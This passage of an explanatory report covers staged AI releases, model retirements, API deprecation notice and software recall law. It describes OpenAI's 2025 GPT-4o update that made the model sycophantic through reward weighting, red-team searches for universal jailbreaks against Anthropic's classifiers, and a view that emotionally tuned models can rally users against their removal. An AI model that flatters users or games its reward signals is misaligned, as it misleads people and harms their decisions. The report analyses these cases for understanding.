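Because released weights are permanent, researchers can study the same model for years, and no company or government can take it away overnight, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. These benefits may well outweigh the risks for a weak model. But publishing the files is the one step a company can't reverse, so a company that plans to release weights should finish its staged rollout first, while it still runs the model on its own servers.

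Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem, because competitors can train their own models on a hosted model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. Anthropic warns that they could then release models with similar abilities but without the safeguards, and it uses classifiers to look for distillation attempts.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's first model of this kind, Claude Mythos Preview, had a much more restricted release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on April 7 that the company would not make the model generally available because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* says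 the aim is to give defenders a "head start".

In an ordinary staged rollout, a company releases first to a random sample of users to learn how often harm occurs. Anthropic instead chose its first users because they could make the later stages safer. Attackers with a similar model can't use the flaws these users fix, so r is lower by the time N grows.

How much lower depends on how fast people can fix flaws. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. At a hypothetical rate of 100 fixes a day, maintainers would need 100 days to fix 10,000 flaws. Anthropic explains that software companies usually wait 90 days before publishing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch is ready, so that users have time to update.

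Fable 5 came out on June 9, 63 days after the announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to offering a public version. Some flaws from April were probably still unpatched. The head start therefore depended on Fable's classifiers and on how soon other companies' models could do the same.

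Anthropic's tests of the classifiers were encouraging but limited. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on many requests, and found none. By the rule of three, attackers of similar skill might still find one as often as every 333 hours or so. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them take enough time and resources to find that it can respond in time.

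Some people suspected that the announcement was marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, published by DeepLearning.AI, compares it to OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back its text generator GPT-2 as too dangerous, after which the world welcomed GPT-2's successors, but allows that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The evidence was stronger this time, because Anthropic could point to specific flaws that maintainers had confirmed and fixed, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Still, a dangerous product can be good publicity, and early access was valuable to the large companies that received it.

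Anthropic widened the group in steps. It invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, and those that qualify have fewer requests blocked.

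## GPT-4o, an update rolled back and a model withdrawn

A staged release can stop a fault only if the company's measures get worse when the fault appears. The fault in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, probably made some of those measures look better. OpenAI went back to the earlier version within days. In August it removed GPT-4o itself, and so many people protested that it restored the model for another six months.

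### How training came to favor flattery

The April update made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Someone who wanted to quit a job in a rage was more likely to hear that quitting was a good idea.

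OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several *reward signals* rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked good individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

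An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If approval makes up a share w of the total, the totals are:

honest answer: 8(1 − w) + 5w = 8 − 3w

flattering answer: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w is above one third. A change that raises w from zero to 20% leaves the honest answer ahead, by 7.4 to 6.6. A second change of the same size, which raises w to 40%, puts the flattering answer ahead, by 7.2 to 6.8. Engineers who tested each change separately would have seen the honest answer score higher both times and found nothing wrong.

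### Why the tests didn't stop it

Before a launch, OpenAI ran what it calls offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as math and coding. It also ran safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do. Experienced staff talked to the model to see how it felt to use. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users.

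The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy in the launch process, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy.

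OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease, and it relied on the metrics, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, considers this the biggest mistake. The mistake was easier to make than it looks in hindsight, because testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out fine. But nobody had measured what was bothering these testers, so the good metrics were not evidence that they were wrong.

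A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. If flattery raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 83%, testing more people just makes the company more confident that the update is an improvement. The sample-size calculations used in staged rollouts protect only against chance results.

### Four days from release to rollback

OpenAI described the timing in some detail:

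| Step | Date in 2025 | Days after the rollout finished |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout starts | Thursday, April 24 | −1 |
| Rollout finishes | Friday, April 25 | 0 |
| OpenAI recognizes the problem | By Sunday, April 27 | 2 |
| OpenAI changes the system prompt | Late on Sunday, April 27 | 2 |
| Rollback starts | Monday, April 28 | 3 |
| Rollback finishes | About Tuesday, April 29 | 4 |

OpenAI acted quickly, given that the fault set off no alarm and it was a weekend. X was much slower to act on Grok, and Apple on its news summaries.

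The change to the system prompt was a stopgap that didn't require replacing the model, and OpenAI says it reduced much of the harm. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

The rollout was the weaker part. After the small A/B test, OpenAI released the update to everyone in about a day. If it had held the update at 5% of users until Sunday, the update would have reached far fewer people, but still tens of millions, which is plenty to generate complaints.

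### What a fast rollback left behind

ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account. If each of them used the default model on two days a week, about 143 million people used it each day. That comes to roughly 350 million days of use in the two and a half days between the end of the rollout and the new system prompt. If one in a million of those days led to a seriously bad decision that the person would not otherwise have made, about 350 people would have been harmed. The one in a million is a guess, but it shows why a few days matter for a default with this many users.

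The rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. OpenAI's two accounts describe how it fixed the model and its testing, but they do not mention any attempt to contact people who had talked to the faulty version about matters such as their medication or marriage.

Users also had little chance to protect themselves. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected it to be subtle, and it explained too little about the changes in its release notes. Users could write custom instructions asking for blunter answers, but they first had to notice the change, and someone who feels unusually well understood is unlikely to look for a setting.

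It is also unclear how good the restored version was. OpenAI described its answers as more balanced, and months of ordinary use had produced no comparable outcry. But OpenAI had launched that version without a sycophancy test too. A company that rolls back an update knows only as much about the restored version as it measured when it launched that version. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that when GPT-5 came out that August, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among its improvements. Emotional reliance is different from flattery but closely related to it, so the comparison suggests that the restored model had some of the same weakness.

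### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- treat faults of behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good
- add sycophancy tests to its launch process and improve its other evaluations
- give more weight to the staff who try the model by hand
- let volunteers try some updates before launch
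- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations
- let users choose between several default personalities.

The last promise is the easiest to check. According to OpenAI (2026), by January 2026 people could pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. These options help because one default can't suit hundreds of millions of people, although most will probably keep the preset style.

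OpenAI also publishes changes to ChatGPT's models in its *Model Release Notes*, which is a clear improvement on an unannounced update. The promises about testing are harder for outsiders to verify, because a company can publish test results but only its staff know whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a launch.

Another change gave users less control. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, regardless of which model the user had picked. Wu reports that later that month the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Switching may well have protected people in distress from a model that tended to agree with them, but it also meant that someone who had chosen GPT-4o could start a conversation with it and finish with another model.

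### GPT-4o removed and restored

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and by Wu's count it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 became the default and most users lost access to GPT-4o. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes one protester who had used the model as a creative partner and called losing it without prior notice "a huge blow to business".

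Within 24 hours, OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them ample notice before any future retirement, as Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) reports.

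In August, OpenAI had changed the default to GPT-5 and removed the option to use GPT-4o at the same time. Changing only the default would have moved most people to GPT-5, as research on defaults would predict, and left the rest with a choice. Paying users had roughly this arrangement after the reversal.

The August withdrawal differed from the April rollback mostly in how long people had used the version being removed. In April, nobody relied much on a version that was four days old, so OpenAI could remove it and be thanked for doing so. By August, people had spent over a year learning how GPT-4o responded, and some had come to think of it as a friend. A quick withdrawal therefore usually disrupts users little in a feature's first week and much more after a year.

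### How the removal affected users

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, and two researchers read them all. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, for example by calling it a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Around 6% did both. Lai also found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to demand rights for users, which suggests that people were angry about how OpenAI made the change as well as about the change itself.

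These percentages describe posts from a small, vocal group of 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate grief or anger when they write for an audience. More than half of the posts fit none of the study's categories.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* covers many more posts, 61,846 in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute. People wanted to keep GPT-4o because of what they had built up with it, and many doubted that its successors could adequately replace it. This study also includes only people who used the hashtag, so its larger sample does not make it more representative of ChatGPT's users.

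Some of the distress was real. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who likened the old model to a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." Earlier studies of companion apps found similar reactions. When the app Soulmate shut down, some users described the loss as a death. These accounts don't show how many people suffered, how badly, or for how long. To find out, researchers would have to survey a random sample of GPT-4o's users before and after the change.

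Users may also have been wrong about what they had lost. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which assessed the psychological safety of several generations of GPT models, concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, people were reacting to some other difference, perhaps in style or in how cautiously the models handle a crisis. They could still grieve for a familiar voice even if its replacement scored just as well.

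### The retirement in February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Fifteen days' notice is hard to call ample for someone who had used the model every day for a year and a half. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, universities and companies could keep using it until April 3, 64 days after the announcement, but only in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for a particular task. Old conversations moved to newer models by default.

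OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o because newer models had better personalities and more settings, because maintaining old models distracted it from improving the ones most people use, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage is small partly because most people could no longer choose the model. OpenAI did not specify which users it had counted. If it counted everyone, and 5% of users were paying subscribers, then 0.1% of the total was 2% of those who could choose the model. OpenAI also did not give the number of people, but 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users from the previous spring would be 500,000. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own versions of the model before OpenAI withdrew it.

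Possible harm to users is a stronger argument for retiring GPT-4o than low use. If the model encouraged unhealthy reliance, the people most upset to lose it may be the ones it was harming. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who treats the attachment itself as a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to campaign against its removal. On this view, the protests are a reason to retire the model sooner.

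The same facts also support going slowly. Someone who relies on a chatbot for comfort is poorly prepared to lose it at two weeks' notice, whether or not the reliance was healthy. If, for example, keeping the model does one unit of harm per user each month, through bad advice and deepening dependence, and removing it does six units at once, removal takes six months to prevent as much harm as it causes. A gentler withdrawal that does three units of harm takes three months, plus the preparation time. Nobody has measured the harm of keeping or removing GPT-4o.

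OpenAI could have closed the model to new users in August 2025 and let existing users stay for a fixed period. This would have kept new people from becoming attached while existing users adjusted. OpenAI could also easily have been kinder. Wu reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration, and that an OpenAI employee later wrote on X that they hoped the model "dies soon".

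### Fixed versions and names that move

Many organizations use these models through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. They usually choose between two kinds of model name. One kind, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, refers to a *fixed version*, or snapshot, which is meant to stay the same until the provider retires it. The other, such as chatgpt-4o-latest, refers to the newest version, so the model can change without the customer doing anything.

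An app that used a fixed version of GPT-4o would not have received the sycophantic update in April 2025. An app whose model name tracked the version in ChatGPT probably did. But a fixed version keeps its old faults, and its users don't get improvements unless they switch.

OpenAI still offers a model name, chat-latest, that it can switch to a new version. It did so on November 24, 2026, and it recommends other models for finished products, according to its *Changelog*. Google emails customers two weeks before it changes the model behind one of its "latest" names.

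OpenAI never gave customers a fixed version of the GPT-4o that people were fighting to keep. In March 2025, it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated model, but Wu found that the newest snapshot was still the one from November 2024. OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest from the API in February 2026 after about three months' notice (VentureBeat, *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*). Developers had roughly six times as long to prepare as people who talked to the model in ChatGPT.

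### How much notice providers give

The main providers' rules for API customers differ a good deal:

| Provider | Notice before retirement | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialized models; previews may get only 2 weeks | GPT-4.1: 92 days |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before; previews get 30 days | GPT-4o (November 2024 version): retired October 1, 2026 |
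| Google | At least 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days |

OpenAI seems to have broken its own rule requiring six months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots. On October 14, 2026, it announced that they would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. The rule allows exceptions for safety and compliance, but OpenAI lists neither reason beside these models. The shutdown comes "without required notice", according to a complaint in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

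Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. In 2024, its *Model Deprecations* policy promised at least six months' notice and guaranteed that a new model would be available for at least a year. The current version, *Model deprecations*, still gives each new model an earliest retirement date, usually a year after launch. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that customers then have to switch models and researchers lose models they were studying. It has committed to preserving the models' weights and hopes to make old models available again someday.

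Google's recent changes are the hardest for a cautious customer. On September 18, 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to existing users but said the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Forty-five days later, it announced that from December 1 it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's notes.

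Redirecting requests keeps many apps running, which most customers probably want, but it also means they get answers from a model they didn't ask for. If the provider returned an error instead, as Anthropic does, the app would stop and someone would notice. The redirect is clearly better for an app that suggests recipes, but if an app helps decide who gets a loan, an outage may be safer than a model nobody has tested.

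Microsoft lets many customers upgrade when a new default appears, wait until the old version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. If they refuse, the service stops on the retirement date. For high-risk and regulated uses, Microsoft's technical blog recommends upgrading manually after formally certifying the new model.

### A hospital that needs 14 weeks

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft the letters that patients take home. Doctors check the drafts, but they are busy, so the hospital tests every new model before using it. It needs:

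- 2 weeks to plan the work and gather old cases
- 4 weeks for doctors to check the new model's letters
- 3 weeks to correct the instructions and test again
- 3 weeks for the patient safety committee to decide
- 2 weeks to introduce the model one ward at a time.

The total is 14 weeks, or 98 days. The four weeks of checking are not excessive. By the rule of three, the hospital needs about 3,000 letters without a serious error to be confident that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000. Four doctors who each check 40 letters a day would take 19 working days.

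| Notice or testing time | Days | Compared with the 98 the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's six-month minimum | About 182 | 84 to spare |
| OpenAI's notice for GPT-4.1 | 92 | 6 short |
| Microsoft's usual time to test a replacement | About 90 | 8 short |
| Anthropic's minimum | 60 | 38 short |
| Google's notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 69 short |

The hospital can still meet Microsoft's schedule. It knows the retirement date from the start, so it can finish the two weeks of planning before Microsoft names a replacement, and the remaining 84 days of work fit into the 90. Microsoft argues that if it chose a replacement earlier, the model might be out of date by the time customers moved to it.

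A hospital that must keep patient data in one region may have less time to test a replacement model. According to Microsoft, when it retired two older versions of GPT-4o in March 2026, it moved customers on its regional service to GPT-5.1, which had not been available on that service before. Those customers could test GPT-5.1 elsewhere before the move, but not on the regional service where they would use it.

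With Anthropic, the hospital can avoid the gap by testing the new model before the notice arrives. The recommended replacement for Claude Opus 4.5 appears to have come out on September 22, 2026, judging by the replacement's earliest retirement date, and Anthropic gave notice for the old model on November 23. Testing from the release date would have given the hospital 122 days. It would have had to assume that Anthropic would recommend that model, which was fairly safe to assume.

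If the hospital starts late and is 38 days short, it has to write the letters by hand or use a model it hasn't finished testing. At 200 letters a day and five extra minutes per letter, writing by hand takes about 630 more hours of staff time. If the model puts a serious error into 1 letter in 2,000, using it produces about four such letters. Most hospitals would probably accept the extra work, but they would have to decide without knowing the error rate, which the test was meant to measure.

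The hospital also has to repeat this work for each new model. If each model lasts a year and takes 14 weeks to replace, the hospital spends more than a quarter of its time preparing for the next one. Small organizations may not manage this, and some take risks without fully realizing it. In *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a post on Google's developer forum, a company explains that even minor changes in the model's output would endanger its whole system. The company had built that system on a preview model, which Google can withdraw with two weeks' notice and has since shut down.

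Some customers can keep using older models for longer than others. OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, while Microsoft grants no extensions. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, administrators of company and university ChatGPT accounts can turn on some older models for a limited period. A hospital could run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no company could retire it, but the hospital would then have to find and fix faults itself.

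## Product recall when the product is software

OpenAI chose to roll back the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. No recall law set a deadline or required anyone outside the company to check the result. If a car sold in the United States has a safety defect, however, the manufacturer must report it, tell the owners and fix it for free, even if the fix is a software update that the car downloads overnight. Tesla and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have both recalled AI driving software under these rules, and their recalls provide some evidence of what a recall duty achieves for software.

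### How a recall runs in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before companies build them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* explains. It relies on companies to find and correct faults afterward. A recall goes roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer decides that a vehicle breaks a federal standard or has a safety defect, meaning one that creates an unreasonable risk of crashes or injuries. It then has five working days to report this to NHTSA.
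2. It offers a free remedy, which can be a repair, a replacement or a refund. In one 2026 recall, according to a letter from NHTSA, Tesla is buying the cars back.
3. It writes to the owners, normally within 60 days of its report, after sending NHTSA a draft of the letter.
4. It reports how many vehicles it has corrected, for eight consecutive quarters and then once a year for three years. Alex Ansley, who heads NHTSA's recall division, set out this schedule in a letter to Waymo.

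The five days start when the manufacturer decides that a defect exists, not when the first car crashes, so a company can delay the deadline by continuing to study the problem. NHTSA can respond by opening its own investigation, and it can order a recall if the company refuses. If it doubts that a remedy worked, it can open a *recall query* to investigate the remedy.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission handles most other goods, from toys to heaters. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report a possible serious hazard to the commission within 24 hours of getting information that points to one.

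### How many products get fixed

The Congressional Research Service puts the combined completion rate for vehicle recalls from 2010 to 2014 at 67%, so about a third of the recalled vehicles did not get the free repair. NHTSA has kept publishing figures since the last report that Congress required, and NHTSA (2025) describes a process that focuses on recalls with unusually poor results.

A recall's completion rate depends on which vehicles are counted. On NHTSA's quarterly form, a vehicle counts as remedied if the company repaired it, inspected it and found nothing to repair, or took it back into stock. The form lists separately the vehicles that were scrapped, stolen or exported, and those whose owners the company couldn't reach. Suppose a company recalls 1,000 cars, repairs 600 and learns that 100 of the others have been scrapped. It has repaired 60% of all the cars, or 67% of those that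 weren't scrapped.

For consumer products the choice matters even more. At a 2017 workshop, the Commission's staff reported that companies corrected about 65% of recalled products overall, but only about 6% of those that consumers already had. The overall figure is higher because it includes stock in warehouses and shops, which companies can easily take back. If they took back all of it, the two percentages would imply that about 63% of the recalled products had never reached a customer. The 6% may also understate how many recalled products consumers no longer have, since people throw away cheap ones without telling anyone.

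Remote updates do much better than either figure. The table compares three Tesla recalls after six quarterly reports, using data from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) on Autopilot, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) on software that may not detect an open hood, and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) on air bags that may tear.

| Recall | Correction | Vehicles | Remedied after six reports |
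|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Remote update | 2,031,220 | 98.6% |
| Unlatched hood | Remote update | 1,849,638 | 99.0% |
| Air bag | Physical repair | 487 | 74.9% |

Tesla had updated 89.7% of the cars in its Autopilot recall by the end of March 2024, less than four months after filing it. By the end of 2025 it had updated 98.8%, leaving 23,728 cars without the update. Tesla reported none of the 2 million recalled cars as scrapped, stolen or exported. That is hard to believe after two years, so some of those 23,728 are probably no longer on American roads.

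### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot combines a cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which steers the car within its lane. The driver has to pay attention the whole time. In the investigation behind the recall, NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part.

Tesla filed the recall on December 12, 2023, because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It had begun a series of meetings with NHTSA about the problem eight weeks earlier. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* told owners that the free update would start to reach some cars around December 12. Tesla began notifying owners by letter on February 10, so many cars probably had the new software before the letters arrived.

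The update had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two of the models
- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- an option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever.

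None of these measures stopped people from using Autopilot on ordinary streets. Fortune (2024) reported that the recall was also supposed to address whether Autopilot should work outside limited-access highways, and that Tesla responded by adding more warnings on roads with intersections.

The single-pull option addresses a danger in the older arrangement, in which a driver who bumps the steering wheel can cancel Autosteer while the cruise control keeps the car at speed. The driver may think the car is still steering itself. With the option on, the same bump turns off both functions, and the car slows enough for the driver to notice.

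### NHTSA's doubts about the remedy

According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, the agency closed its original investigation in April 2024 and opened a recall query to find out whether the remedy worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars that had the update. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path; in six, it lost grip on a slippery road; and in five, the driver had accidentally canceled Autosteer while the cruise control stayed on.

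In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA raised other concerns. When engineers at its test center covered the driver-facing camera, they could find no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings started. Tesla had adjusted one part of the remedy after releasing it. It had also issued separate updates for related kinds of crashes, including those on wet roads, without making those updates part of the recall.

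The single-pull option was off by default in cars that received the update. The owner had to find it in a menu, and the driver could turn it off, even while driving. The five drivers who accidentally canceled Autosteer presumably didn't have the option on, because with it on, cruise control would have turned off too. NHTSA asked Tesla why the option wasn't the default and how many cars had it on each week.

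Tesla may have worried that drivers are used to what a lever does, and that changing it overnight could surprise them and cause new accidents. That would be a reason to give clear notice or ask each driver to choose, rather than leave the option in a menu, where research on defaults suggests few people will turn it on.

Twenty crashes don't by themselves prove that the remedy failed. The update halved the number if the old software would have led to 40 over the same period, but did nothing if it would have led to 20. To tell which is the case, NHTSA needs to know how far people drove with each version, and it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the remedy.

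More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not seem to have published a conclusion. In March 2026 it raised a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. According to CBT News, the investigation covers nine crashes linked to the system in poor visibility, and a Tesla update for the problem might have prevented only three of them.

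### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In the fall of 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, attributes the problem to a new software version. Waymo designs its cars to stay out of the way of vehicles with priority, such as buses. The new version changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, so it sometimes classified a stopped Waymo as blocking the school bus. The car then drove on to clear the way.

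| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty version, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| September 22 | First known incident |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | Waymo decides on an urgent fix |
| November 5–17 | The fix reaches all 3,067 cars in stages |
| December 2 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo reports the recall to NHTSA |

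The recall was therefore complete before it officially began. Waymo reported 12 citations related to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14, and no collisions.

But the violations continued. In a letter to Waymo, the Austin Independent School District in Texas counted 19 since the start of the school year, including five after November 5, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one, a student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the update, but that can't explain the later cases. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives the district's count as 24 by mid-January. Education Week (2026) gives 23 for Austin, and nine for Atlanta since May 2025.

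The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, examined one of the January cases. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account in which an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus on January 12. The car then sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

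The November update could not have prevented this, because it fixed a different reason why a car might pass a bus. The cause here was a remote worker's wrong answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop, so many people also break the standard Waymo failed to meet. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass buses before deciding on the recall.

Austin ISD asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children were getting on and off school buses. Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned to file a recall for its software fix. The district was still asking in January, so Waymo presumably hadn't agreed. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have cost the company some fares but removed the hazard while engineers worked out whether the fix was enough.

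On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), most of the incidents in the query happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Only five of Austin's first 19 violations came after November 5, so NHTSA is probably counting later ones too.

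Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). Schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Still, Austin alone had been counting about one a week in term time, so several months of school without a citation probably reflects real improvement. If so, the recall was finished months before the hazard was under control.

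### Delivering an update and removing the hazard

A completion rate measures delivery. How much harm a recall prevents depends on two other things as well:

share of harm prevented = c × a × e

Here c is the share of products that receive the correction, a is the share of those in which it is active, and e is the share of harm it prevents when active.

Tesla's update with the single-pull option is on 98.8% of cars. If 10% of owners turn the option on, and it prevents 80% of the crashes it is meant for, the recall prevents about 8% of those crashes. The air bag recall reached only 75% of its cars, but a new air bag doesn't have to be switched on, so that recall prevents 75% of the harm if the replacements all work. The 10% and 80% are invented, but the Tesla recall could easily have prevented a smaller share of the harm it targeted than the air bag recall did, even though it reached more of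 its cars.

In Waymo's case, c and a were both 100% because the company owned the cars and the fix had no off switch, so only e was uncertain. For Tesla's visibility update, three crashes out of nine would make e about a third, though nine crashes are too few for a reliable estimate.

Remote corrections can work well. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation of failing power steering after Tesla had recalled about 376,000 cars and corrected them with a software update, according to Quartz (2026). That fault was in the car, and engineers could measure whether the steering still failed. The Autopilot defect was partly in how people used the car, which is harder to correct and to measure. Many problems with AI features also lie partly in how people use them, including overreliance on a summary or a chatbot.

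A company can also release a fix that it knows is incomplete. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that all the affected vehicles had received an "interim remedy". That label is useful because outsiders can see that the company still has work to do. Companies that update AI features rarely distinguish between interim and final fixes.

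### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act defines *recall* more broadly than most people would, as any measure to get an AI system back from the organizations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A provider that used a kill switch to disable a system for everyone would therefore have recalled it. *Withdrawal* means keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, for example by only stopping sales.

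The main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives AI for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, *deployers*, the organizations using the system. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Deployers that see such a risk must stop using the system and report the risk.

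The "has reason to think" trigger is stricter than the American one because a provider can't postpone the duty by delaying its own decision. But Article 20 is aimed at organizations and doesn't require the provider to contact a job applicant whom a faulty system has already rejected.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The deployer holds this control, so a university using AI to grade exams could stop the system for its own students but not for those at other universities. The students couldn't stop it at all. The university would also need a plan for the exams the system hadn't graded yet.

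None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates its signature to July 8 and its entry into force to July 27, six days before the original deadline. The current dates are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
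|---|---|
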